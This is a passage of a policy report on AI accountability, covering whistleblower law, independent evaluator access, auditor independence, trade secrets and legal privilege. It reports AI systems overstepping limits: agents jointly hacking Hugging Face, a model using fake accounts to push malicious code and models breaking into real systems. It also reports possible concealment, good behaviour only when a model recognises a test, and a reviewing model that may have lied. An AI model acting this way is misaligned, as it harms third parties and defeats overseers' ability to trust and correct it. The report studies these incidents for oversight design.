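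The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, so in principle it has the same gap as California's older law. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. An engineer whose employer ignored such a risk could probably report that as a breach. The directive has covered the AI Act as a whole only since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can write anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can ask follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox without learning who sent the report. But for the channel's first eight months, people who used it could not be sure the directive would protect them.

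EU whistleblower law also offers limited help to Americans. A researcher in San Francisco can write to the EU's AI Office, but if fired for it, would probably have to rely on American law. California's SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the authorities to which covered employees can safely report.

### The federal bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. The OpenAI engineer who saw the June alarm would therefore have had a better claim under this bill than under SB 53.

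The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The proposal had not become law when they wrote in August.

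An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that after 180 days the employee could take the case to a federal court and a jury. This matters because administrative cases can take years. The bill would also prevent companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, where the public might never hear of them. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by the advocacy groups AIWI and CARMA, rates the bill well against best practice on this point.

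Summaries of the Senate bill differ on whether it covers contractors. PolicyRisk's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists them among the people the bill protects, while Sayidali and colleagues describe their inclusion as an improvement in the defence amendment. Neither the bill nor the amendment covers unpaid academics or independent researchers, who can lose access to a model if the developer dislikes what they find.

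Contracts are a more serious weakness. The bill would make a silencing agreement unenforceable, but a developer could still ask employees to sign one, and many would not know that it had no legal force. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, which found that broad non-disclosure agreements discourage employees from reporting concerns for this reason.

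The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bans contracts that would impede someone from reporting to the SEC. A company can break the rule by imposing such a contract, even if the contract never stops anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one led to an $18 million penalty. SB 53 similarly forbids developers to make such contracts, but only where they would block reports that the act protects, so a developer could still ask departing staff not to criticise it in public.

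The federal bill also does not make clear whether taking back an employee's shares would count as retaliation, and SB 53 does not mention it. A court might decide that shares in a private company are too hard to value. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding one sentence to the federal bill to name the loss of equity as a form of retaliation. That would have covered the threat Kokotajlo faced, at least if he had taken his concerns to the government.

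### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Few studies have examined why people report wrongdoing and what happens to them afterwards. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each, mainly reading interviews and press reports.

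At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Ten also had a grudge, and eight had a financial motive. Money may have been the only motive for just one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 25 eventually reported it to someone outside.

They often paid for it. Between 17 and 20 suffered retaliation, and the careers of 13 to 17 were damaged. At least six lost their jobs unjustly and four received death threats. (Beri and Baker give ranges where their sources did not settle what had happened.)

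A sample of famous whistleblowers can give a badly wrong estimate of how often employers retaliate. Imagine that 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and their employers retaliate against 100 of them. Retaliation makes a good news story, so 20 of those 100 become well known, compared with 10 of the other 900. A researcher who studied the 30 famous cases would find a retaliation rate of 67%, when the true rate was 10%. The sample could also understate retaliation, since an employer may frighten some people so badly that nobody ever hears of them.

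Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias and say it partly explains why their sample included only four anonymous whistleblowers. They also had no comparable group of people who knew about wrongdoing and kept quiet, so their data cannot show what makes an employee speak up. Their finding on moral motives agrees with an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who cited integrity, justice and altruism even though they stood to receive a share of any money recovered. But whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe their own motives favorably.

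### Paying for information

The study provides little evidence on whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. There is more evidence from the SEC's programme, which pays 10% to 30% of the money collected to people whose information leads to a successful case. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold, an average of about $5 million each. Since no award can exceed 30%, their information must have helped the authorities collect at least $7.3 billion.

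Those totals show that paid informants contributed to some very large cases, but not how many would have come forward without the money. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report, though findings conflict on whether payment weakens moral motives.

Most tips to the SEC do not lead to an award. In fiscal year 2024, it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, many of whom had probably sent their information years earlier. Critics say that only 30 to 50 staff sort the tips, which would mean each handles about 500 to 830 a year. A small AI office could be similarly overloaded.

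A percentage reward would also be too small under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower who received 30% of it would get $300,000, less than a fifth of Kokotajlo's $1.7 million in equity. A 30% reward would match that equity only if the penalty were about $5.7 million. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI unless penalties are large enough to compensate people for giving up lucrative careers. They add that the reward must stay below the penalty, or an employee and a company could arrange a violation and split the profit.

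Whistleblower awards set as a percentage of the fine would not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no fine. A government could pay for such reports from a fixed fund, with the amount depending on how useful officials found the information.

### Leaks, weak claims and guarded colleagues

Companies fear that a whistleblower could take valuable code to a competitor or reveal how to make a weapon. The federal bill and SB 53 limit this risk by protecting reports only to officials and people inside the company, not to journalists or rivals. The trade-off is that if officials ignore a report, the employee has no protected way to warn the public. Officials can also lose or leak documents, so a law could ask employees to leave out hazardous details at first. For example, an engineer can report that a model passed a test of dangerous biology knowledge without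 attaching the model's answers.

Weak and opportunistic claims are a fair concern, since someone who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report to make that harder. Under SB 53, a developer can still dismiss that person if it has clear evidence that it would have done so anyway, which good personnel records would usually provide. Employees must have reasonable cause for what they report, but they remain protected if they turn out to be wrong. This is necessary because nobody can be certain about a new danger. A bad motive also doesn't make a report false. A third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had grudges, and the cases were still serious enough to become well known.

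The effect of protection on candour inside a company is harder to know. If managers think anyone in a meeting might call the attorney general, they may invite fewer people and write less down. Nobody appears to have measured this in AI companies. But employees who expect punishment for raising a problem are not candid either, and half of the whistleblowers in the sample tried an internal route first. Protection may also encourage managers to share some information. LawAI points out that employees may go to the attorney general if they think their company has failed to report an incident, which gives a developer a reason to tell them when it has reported one.

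## Independent access for evaluators

Whistleblower laws work only if someone inside a company decides to take a personal risk. Independent evaluators are people or organizations outside a developer whose job is to look for problems by testing its models or examining its safety practices. How much they can find and tell the public depends on what the developer lets them see and what they are allowed to publish.

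### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What evaluators can examine | Concealment they could catch | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The released model, as customers use it | Advertised scores that the product can't match | Unreleased models; abilities behind refusals and filters |
| Deeper access to the model | Versions without safeguards, full written reasoning, internal workings | A test too weak to find a danger | Results the developer left out; how staff use the model |
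| Documents and logs | All test results, full risk assessments, records of alarms | A selective report; a false account of safeguards | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | Reasons for decisions; tests that managers rejected | Deliberate gaps in testing or record-keeping | What staff don't know or won't say |

Public access was enough to show that the Llama 4 model Meta released ranked far below the variant the company had advertised. Such access is much less useful for testing dangerous capabilities, because when a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a virus, a tester can't tell whether the model has the knowledge.

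Evaluators with deeper access can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and they can test it more thoroughly than the developer did. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. A developer that makes ten attempts has only an 18% chance of seeing a success, so it can probably report truthfully that the model failed every time. Evaluators who make 200 attempts have a 98% chance of seeing at least one success.

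Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising the test. Evaluators who see only the models' actions can't easily settle this, since the models would behave well in either case.

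Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such testing also reveals little about whether a company's monitoring covers every use of a model, or what staff do when an alarm goes off. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that led the attack, so no pre-release test would have covered it.

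Access to internal documents can expose selective reporting. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but it left out the uncertainty, and only someone with both versions could notice the omission.

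A request for records can also lead a company to find incidents that its own search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

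Interviews give evaluators information that records leave out. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used staff interviews as well as internal documents and written answers. A log can record that an alarm sounded and a test continued, but staff have to explain why they let it continue. They may not speak frankly if their manager arranged the interview. SB 53 also does not list outside evaluators among the people staff can safely report to.

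### OpenAI's agents: an investigation with limits

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to study what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, such as how the agents had collaborated and whether they had tried to hide their actions. Those 18 days were about a quarter of the time between 12 May, when the agents were already leaving one another notes, and 20 July, when OpenAI linked them to the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter window, 7 to 13 July. The formal window was longer, but virtually all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later.

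OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope, as was whether the hacking filters OpenAI had switched off would have stopped the attack. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The investigators could therefore explain in detail how about 700 agents came to join an attack, but not why staff let the tests continue after the alarm on 27 June. These omissions matter a good deal because detecting concealment depends on establishing what a company knew and when. The fullest public account of that is OpenAI's own 37-page report, which the investigators had not seen before publication. Checking its claims was not part of their job.

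OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public, except for the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some details of how the research prototype was trained and used, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to OpenAI. METR could tell readers whether it believed important information was missing, and it said OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those METR noted.

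Within these limits, OpenAI was fairly generous. It first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. It initially gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the limitations of that set, it supplied a broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

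Even so, the investigators could not run the prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The transcripts were also far too long to read in the time available, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that model. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

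METR also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Voluntary access can therefore soften a report even when no one makes a threat.

### Anthropic's risk report: a review of one document

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* for August 2026 that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. Its reasons included that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they hide from testers, that severe misalignment would probably have shown up in its assessments, and that monitoring and other safeguards would likely prevent much of the harm.

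Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

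This conclusion was much less reassuring than Anthropic's, even though both rated the risk as low. A model that is safe because it can't do much gives no assurance about the next one, which will be more capable. If Anthropic's methods would not detect a higher risk, the company could use them on the next model and rate its risk as low when it was not.

Anthropic in effect set the scope of the review, because the reviewers worked only from the internal version of its report. They had no wider access to logs or staff and called their review relatively lightweight. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But without the review, readers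 of the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the safeguards. They now know that something was left out, though they still can't judge how serious it was.

Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Veto rights can still mislead readers about reviews in general. If evaluators wrote 100 reviews, half of them critical, and companies vetoed half of the critical ones, readers would see 75 reviews, two-thirds of them favourable. They could not correct for this unless someone published the number of vetoes.

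The terms of access have since improved. Under an arrangement announced in October 2026, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' conclusions, but it can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

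METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) shows what better access terms can add. METR saw extensive non-public data as well as the private report. It could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on any redacted material. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

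Evaluators can also get a report corrected. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published its original review alongside an updated one, explaining the differences. Readers could therefore see what had changed under outside pressure, which a quiet revision before publication would have hidden.

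### Who chooses and pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but auditors in most industries are paid by their clients. The best evidence on how this affects their honesty comes from factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

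Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a private firm audit them every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the bill, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the client. Researchers working with the state's pollution regulator randomly selected 240 of 473 factories to keep this system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

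Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, while the independent checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

Factories in the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations relative to the others, a modest drop compared with the normal differences between factories. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully at factories under the new rules. This suggests that the false reports had more to do with how Gujarat organised the audits than with a few dishonest people.

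The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checking. But it was a randomised trial that compared the reports with physical measurements, which makes it much stronger evidence than a history of audit scandals.

Illinois's SB 315 will require each large developer to hire its own auditor, much as factories in Gujarat hired theirs. The state could keep the annual audit but choose the auditor itself and pay for the work from a levy on developers. An auditor who found a serious problem could then report it without risking the loss of a client.

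Re-checks should be easier for AI models than for factory emissions, which change from hour to hour, because a second team can repeat a test on an identical copy of the model. Suppose an auditor falsifies five of 50 tests. A second team that repeats ten of the 50, chosen at random, has a 69% chance of including at least one of the falsified tests. An auditor that expected to lose its licence if caught would probably not take that risk.

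Assigning auditors at random is harder because few organisations can assess a frontier model. Most competent engineers can measure soot, but a specialist in biological weapons can't replace a specialist in hacking. If there were only three qualified auditors and five developers, every auditor would soon know every developer well. Rotating auditors, with a limit of two or three years at each company, might be more practical.

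Central payment would also leave evaluators dependent on developers for access. METR is funded by donations, but it accepts free computing credits from developers and can't do this work unless they grant it access. In the OpenAI case, it disclosed a worry about future invitations, not fees. To remove that pressure, the law would have to give evaluators a right of access that developers could not withdraw after a critical report.

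### Four ways to organise access

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Whether the developer can refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Developer | Yes, at any time | Companies with the most to hide can stay out |
| Licensed private auditors | Developer or regulator | Not if the law requires an audit | Auditors may try to please their clients |
| Government evaluators | Government | Not if the law gives them power to enter | Governments struggle to hire experts; political pressure |
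| Safe harbour | Researchers choose themselves | It can't punish good-faith research | Researchers mostly see only the public product |

Voluntary access has produced most of the evidence so far, and it came sooner than any law. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their unedited reasoning. xAI did not take part. In theory the public should be suspicious of a developer that refuses, but a company can easily cite security or cost. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge is useful, but a company can meet it by giving a friendly evaluator very little access.

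*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for private auditors. It proposes that they examine whole companies, including internal use of models, security and how managers make safety decisions. It also proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's unverified claims and look at the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

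Brundage and colleagues equate the lowest level with the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. Even a good audit today therefore assumes that the company is broadly honest, so it would catch careless mistakes and exaggeration more reliably than a planned deception like the cigarette companies'.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties and use standard contracts, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. Auditors would need accreditation and would answer to a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies. An audit would lapse when its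 assumptions no longer held, for example because the developer had changed the model.

These are sensible rules, and several match the lessons of Gujarat. The plan is less definite about payment. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay, but doesn't make any of them a condition of an audit. Some of its many authors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, partly because those organisations employ much of the relevant expertise.

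Government evaluators don't need to win clients, and a law can give them powers that developers would not grant by contract. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. This power is mainly for cases where the documents a company has supplied are not enough or there are signs of a serious risk. Members of the US Congress have also proposed federal evaluators.

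Official evaluators can also make serious mistakes. AISI had deliberately connected its hacking exercise to the internet, as was then its standard practice. XenoSpectrum reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August and has stopped allowing internet access in such tests. Its openness is encouraging, but evaluators should have to report their own incidents, just as developers do.

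A safe harbour would stop developers from punishing outside researchers who test their products uninvited. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue over good-faith research and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. The second promise matters because safety research often looks like misuse. Someone checking whether a chatbot will help plan an attack has to ask it for that help, and an automatic filter may close the account. The paper also suggests letting a third party, such as a university, decide who counts as a genuine researcher, so that the company could not exclude its critics.

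Since 2022, US prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. But that policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and a study of whether a chatbot worsens delusions may not count as security research at all. A law could protect researchers who avoid other people's private data, warn the developer before publishing a dangerous flaw and leave out instructions that would help criminals. Brundage and colleagues would similarly make protection depend on following good practice, so that it did not excuse carelessness. Such a safe harbour would cost little and would let hundreds of people ask questions that an official auditor had not thought of, but it would not reveal unpublished tests or unreleased models.

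### Security, cost, expertise and capture

Developers worry, with reason, that evaluators will leak secrets or let someone steal them. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and spent its credits. In May, attackers tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

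An evaluator can reduce the damage from a leak by limiting what each of its staff knows. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Working in the developer's offices on its equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, is safer still because the most sensitive files never leave. However, the developer may then be able to see what the evaluators are looking for.

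Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. METR estimated that its OpenAI investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits, which is 0.08% of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's full duties begin. Serious incidents that call for such an investigation should also be infrequent. A full audit every year would cost more, and a small developer might struggle to pay for one.

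The shortage of experts is much harder to fix. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Someone reading one a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 77 years to read them all. Anthropic used Claude for this review, and outside evaluators will also have to use AI for most of their reading. They could at least choose a model from a different developer and check a random sample by hand. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small auditors could pool their specialists. That would help, but the same few hundred people can earn far more at the companies they would audit.

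That also makes capture likely, meaning that evaluators come to share the interests of the companies they examine. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

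Gyges is right that evaluators lack authority, and the comparison with banks is poor until a law gives them that authority. But METR published its judgment that Anthropic's report could not rule out misalignment while the company still had a veto, which does not look like the work of a captured body. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess or depend on them financially or operationally. By that standard, METR's dependence on companies for access is a bigger problem than its staff's friendships, though a rule against assessing the work of close friends and partners would be a simple precaution.

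In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with an established standard, but no such standard exists for this risk. Cotra was one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, though she writes in a personal capacity. She fears that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on evaluators' private judgment, so she wants the evidence itself to be public.

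Her doubt applies more to judgments about overall risk than to questions of fact. Evaluators can already check whether a developer's monitoring covers every test it runs, how many attempts it made at a dangerous task and whether it left a result out of its report. A company is most likely to be caught concealing facts like these. Experts may reasonably differ on whether the overall risk is "low", so an evaluator's agreement with the company on that judgment should carry little weight unless other experts can see enough of the evidence to disagree.

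## Trade secrets, legal privilege and liability

A worrying document may stay hidden from the public even after an evaluator or a court has seen it. Trade secret law protects companies' real secrets, and legal privilege protects their staff's need to speak frankly to lawyers, but both also let a company legally hide evidence of danger.

### Trade-secret claims

In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's method for training a model clearly qualifies. A finding that the model could help someone make a virus is much less likely to qualify, because the developer mainly wants to keep it from customers, regulators and courts. But a test report usually contains both, so a company that marks the whole report confidential hides the finding along with the method.

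Chemical companies overused confidentiality claims for years. *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the GAO, cites a study which found that more than 90% of the notices it reviewed on planned new chemicals contained information that companies claimed as confidential. In 1990 and 1991 the EPA checked 351 health and safety studies and challenged the secrecy claims in 77 of them, and the company amended its claim every time. One firm had claimed secrecy for its own name, its plant sites and the chemicals in a study that it had already given to its workers' union.

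A company could claim secrecy just by stamping the page. It risked no penalty even if the information had already been printed in a newspaper, while an official who wrongly released a trade secret could go to prison for up to a year. State health officials could not see the confidential data, and GAO found that the claims made it hard for other federal agencies even to know the EPA had it.

A 1986 law on reporting toxic emissions worked much better. The only thing a company could keep secret was a chemical's identity, and a senior official had to sign the claim and give reasons. The EPA could fine those who made false claims. Companies claimed secrecy far less often under it, even for nearly identical data. In 2016 Congress brought the main chemicals law closer to this model. Companies now have to justify most claims when they make them, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company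 renews them.

California's SB 53 is more like the old chemicals law because it doesn't require an executive to sign a developer's redactions or an official to check them. The chemical industry's best argument for secrecy was that naming a new product early would show competitors where a company's research was heading. An AI developer could make the same argument about an unreleased model, but it justifies delaying disclosure by months, not keeping the information secret permanently.

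Courts and agencies have often let companies keep information secret. Sonia Katyal's law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, from about 2019, describes courts that refused to let criminal defendants see the source code of software used to convict them. The Supreme Court ruled the same year that federal agencies may withhold commercial information that a company customarily keeps private and hands over on a promise of privacy. The agency does not have to show that release would help a competitor. A developer that gives its test results to a federal agency on those terms can therefore expect the agency to keep them private, unless a new law requires it to publish them.

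### Lawyer-client privilege and the tobacco files

Lawyer-client privilege lets a company refuse to hand over confidential messages that its staff exchange with its lawyers to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended this to messages from ordinary employees, because lawyers can't advise a company without learning what its staff know. The privilege covers the message but not the facts in it. If an engineer emails a lawyer that a model switched off its monitoring software, an opponent in court can't demand the email but can ask the engineer what the model did.

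However, the opponent has to know enough to ask, and tobacco lawyers exploited this. They picked research projects for the industry, and they had scientific reports from Brown & Williamson's British affiliate sent to lawyers so that the company could claim privilege over them. In 1985 one of the company's lawyers proposed labelling some biological research "deadwood" and shipping it out of the country. A laboratory result does not become legal advice because a lawyer ordered it, but a judge has to read a document closely to tell the difference, and the companies claimed privilege over a great many.

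The main remedy is the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses the privilege by using a lawyer's help to commit or conceal a crime or fraud, even if the lawyer knows nothing about it. However, an opponent needs evidence of the fraud to get the documents that would prove it. In 1989 the Supreme Court eased this by allowing judges to read disputed documents in private if the opponent first shows reasonable grounds for suspicion.

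The exception still took years to work against the cigarette companies. In 1992 a federal judge in New Jersey, H. Lee Sarokin, ruled that the exception applied to papers about the industry's lawyer-run research. An appeals court threw out the ruling on procedural grounds and removed him from the case because his harsh comments about the industry made him appear biased. Minnesota, which sued in 1994, had more success. A court-appointed official sorted the companies' privilege claims into categories and examined samples, and the judge ordered the release of about 39,000 documents. The companies fought the order up to the Supreme Court, which declined to block it in April 1998.

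Minnesota's settlement a month later opened a public depository of more than 30 million pages. The national settlement that November required the companies to put their documents online, and the University of California, San Francisco now hosts an archive of more than 14 million of them. The crime-fraud exception exposed some of the most damaging papers, but the settlements released far more because the states insisted on documents as well as money. The states now suing OpenAI could also insist on documents in any settlement.

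### Protective orders and sealed settlements

Documents that a company has to hand over in a lawsuit often stay secret too. Under a protective order, the other side may use them only in that case. Such orders speed up litigation because the company has less reason to contest each document. In a sealed settlement, the company pays the victim and both sides agree to keep quiet. The company avoids bad publicity, the victim gets paid sooner and the judge has one fewer case. Other people whom the evidence might have protected are not in court to object to either arrangement.

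Secrecy in litigation can keep evidence of danger from regulators and the public. During the 1990s, lawyers for crash victims collected evidence that the tread was peeling off some Firestone tyres at speed. They settled cases confidentially, and some chose not to alert the federal safety regulator because a weak investigation might have hurt their clients' claims. Firestone recalled the tyres in August 2000, and the regulator eventually received reports of 271 deaths. In 2019 Reuters examined 115 of the largest US product-defect cases of the previous 20 years and found that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half.

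Since 1990 Florida has barred its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, and private agreements to conceal one are void. The hazard must already have injured someone and be likely to do so again, which would exclude an AI danger that only a test had revealed. Congress has considered similar bills several times but has passed none. A more modest rule for AI would let courts keep documents from the public but require the parties to send any risk evidence to the safety regulator. The developer would have little reason to fear copying, because the regulator does not compete with it.

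### The chemical amnesty of 1991

A company that has concealed evidence has a reason to keep concealing it if admitting the violation brings a penalty. In 1991 the EPA faced this problem with its substantial-risk rule, which it later accused DuPont of breaking. Congress had written the rule partly because the asbestos industry kept evidence of harm secret, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994). The EPA suspected that companies still held many unreported studies, and companies complained that the heavy fines discouraged them from searching their old files.

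EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) offered companies a one-time deal. A company that signed up had to search its files and hand over every study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. The law at the time allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day, so in theory a single study withheld for a year could have cost more than $9 million. A company with 167 unreported animal studies reached the cap and paid nothing for any beyond that. The cap was sensible because the companies with the most to hide paid the least per study.

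Each study that participants submitted still counted as a violation of the law, and they waived their right to a hearing. A senior official had to certify the final report, and the company had to justify any request for confidentiality when making it. The EPA warned that it would pursue companies that stayed out. It also told companies to stop explaining away bad results. If animals in a study developed significantly more tumours, for example, the company should consider reporting that at once, without first weighing it against other evidence. In April, EPA (1991) agreed to extend the deadline for companies with large archives, but said it would look unfavourably on requests from companies that had not yet submitted anything.

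Companies handed over more than 10,000 studies under the amnesty. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* puts the total number of substantial-risk reports since 1977 at just over 20,000. If that total includes the amnesty studies, they make up about half of those reports. This is strong evidence that companies had been withholding studies on a large scale, though many of them may have misunderstood the rule rather than intended to deceive.

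In exchange, the EPA gave up most of the penalties it could have sought. Some companies had withheld evidence of harm for years and paid less than the research had cost them. The amnesty covered only the EPA's own civil claims for late reporting, so people who had been hurt could still sue. It relied on companies to decide which studies were reportable, and DuPont did not submit its early findings on PFOA under it.

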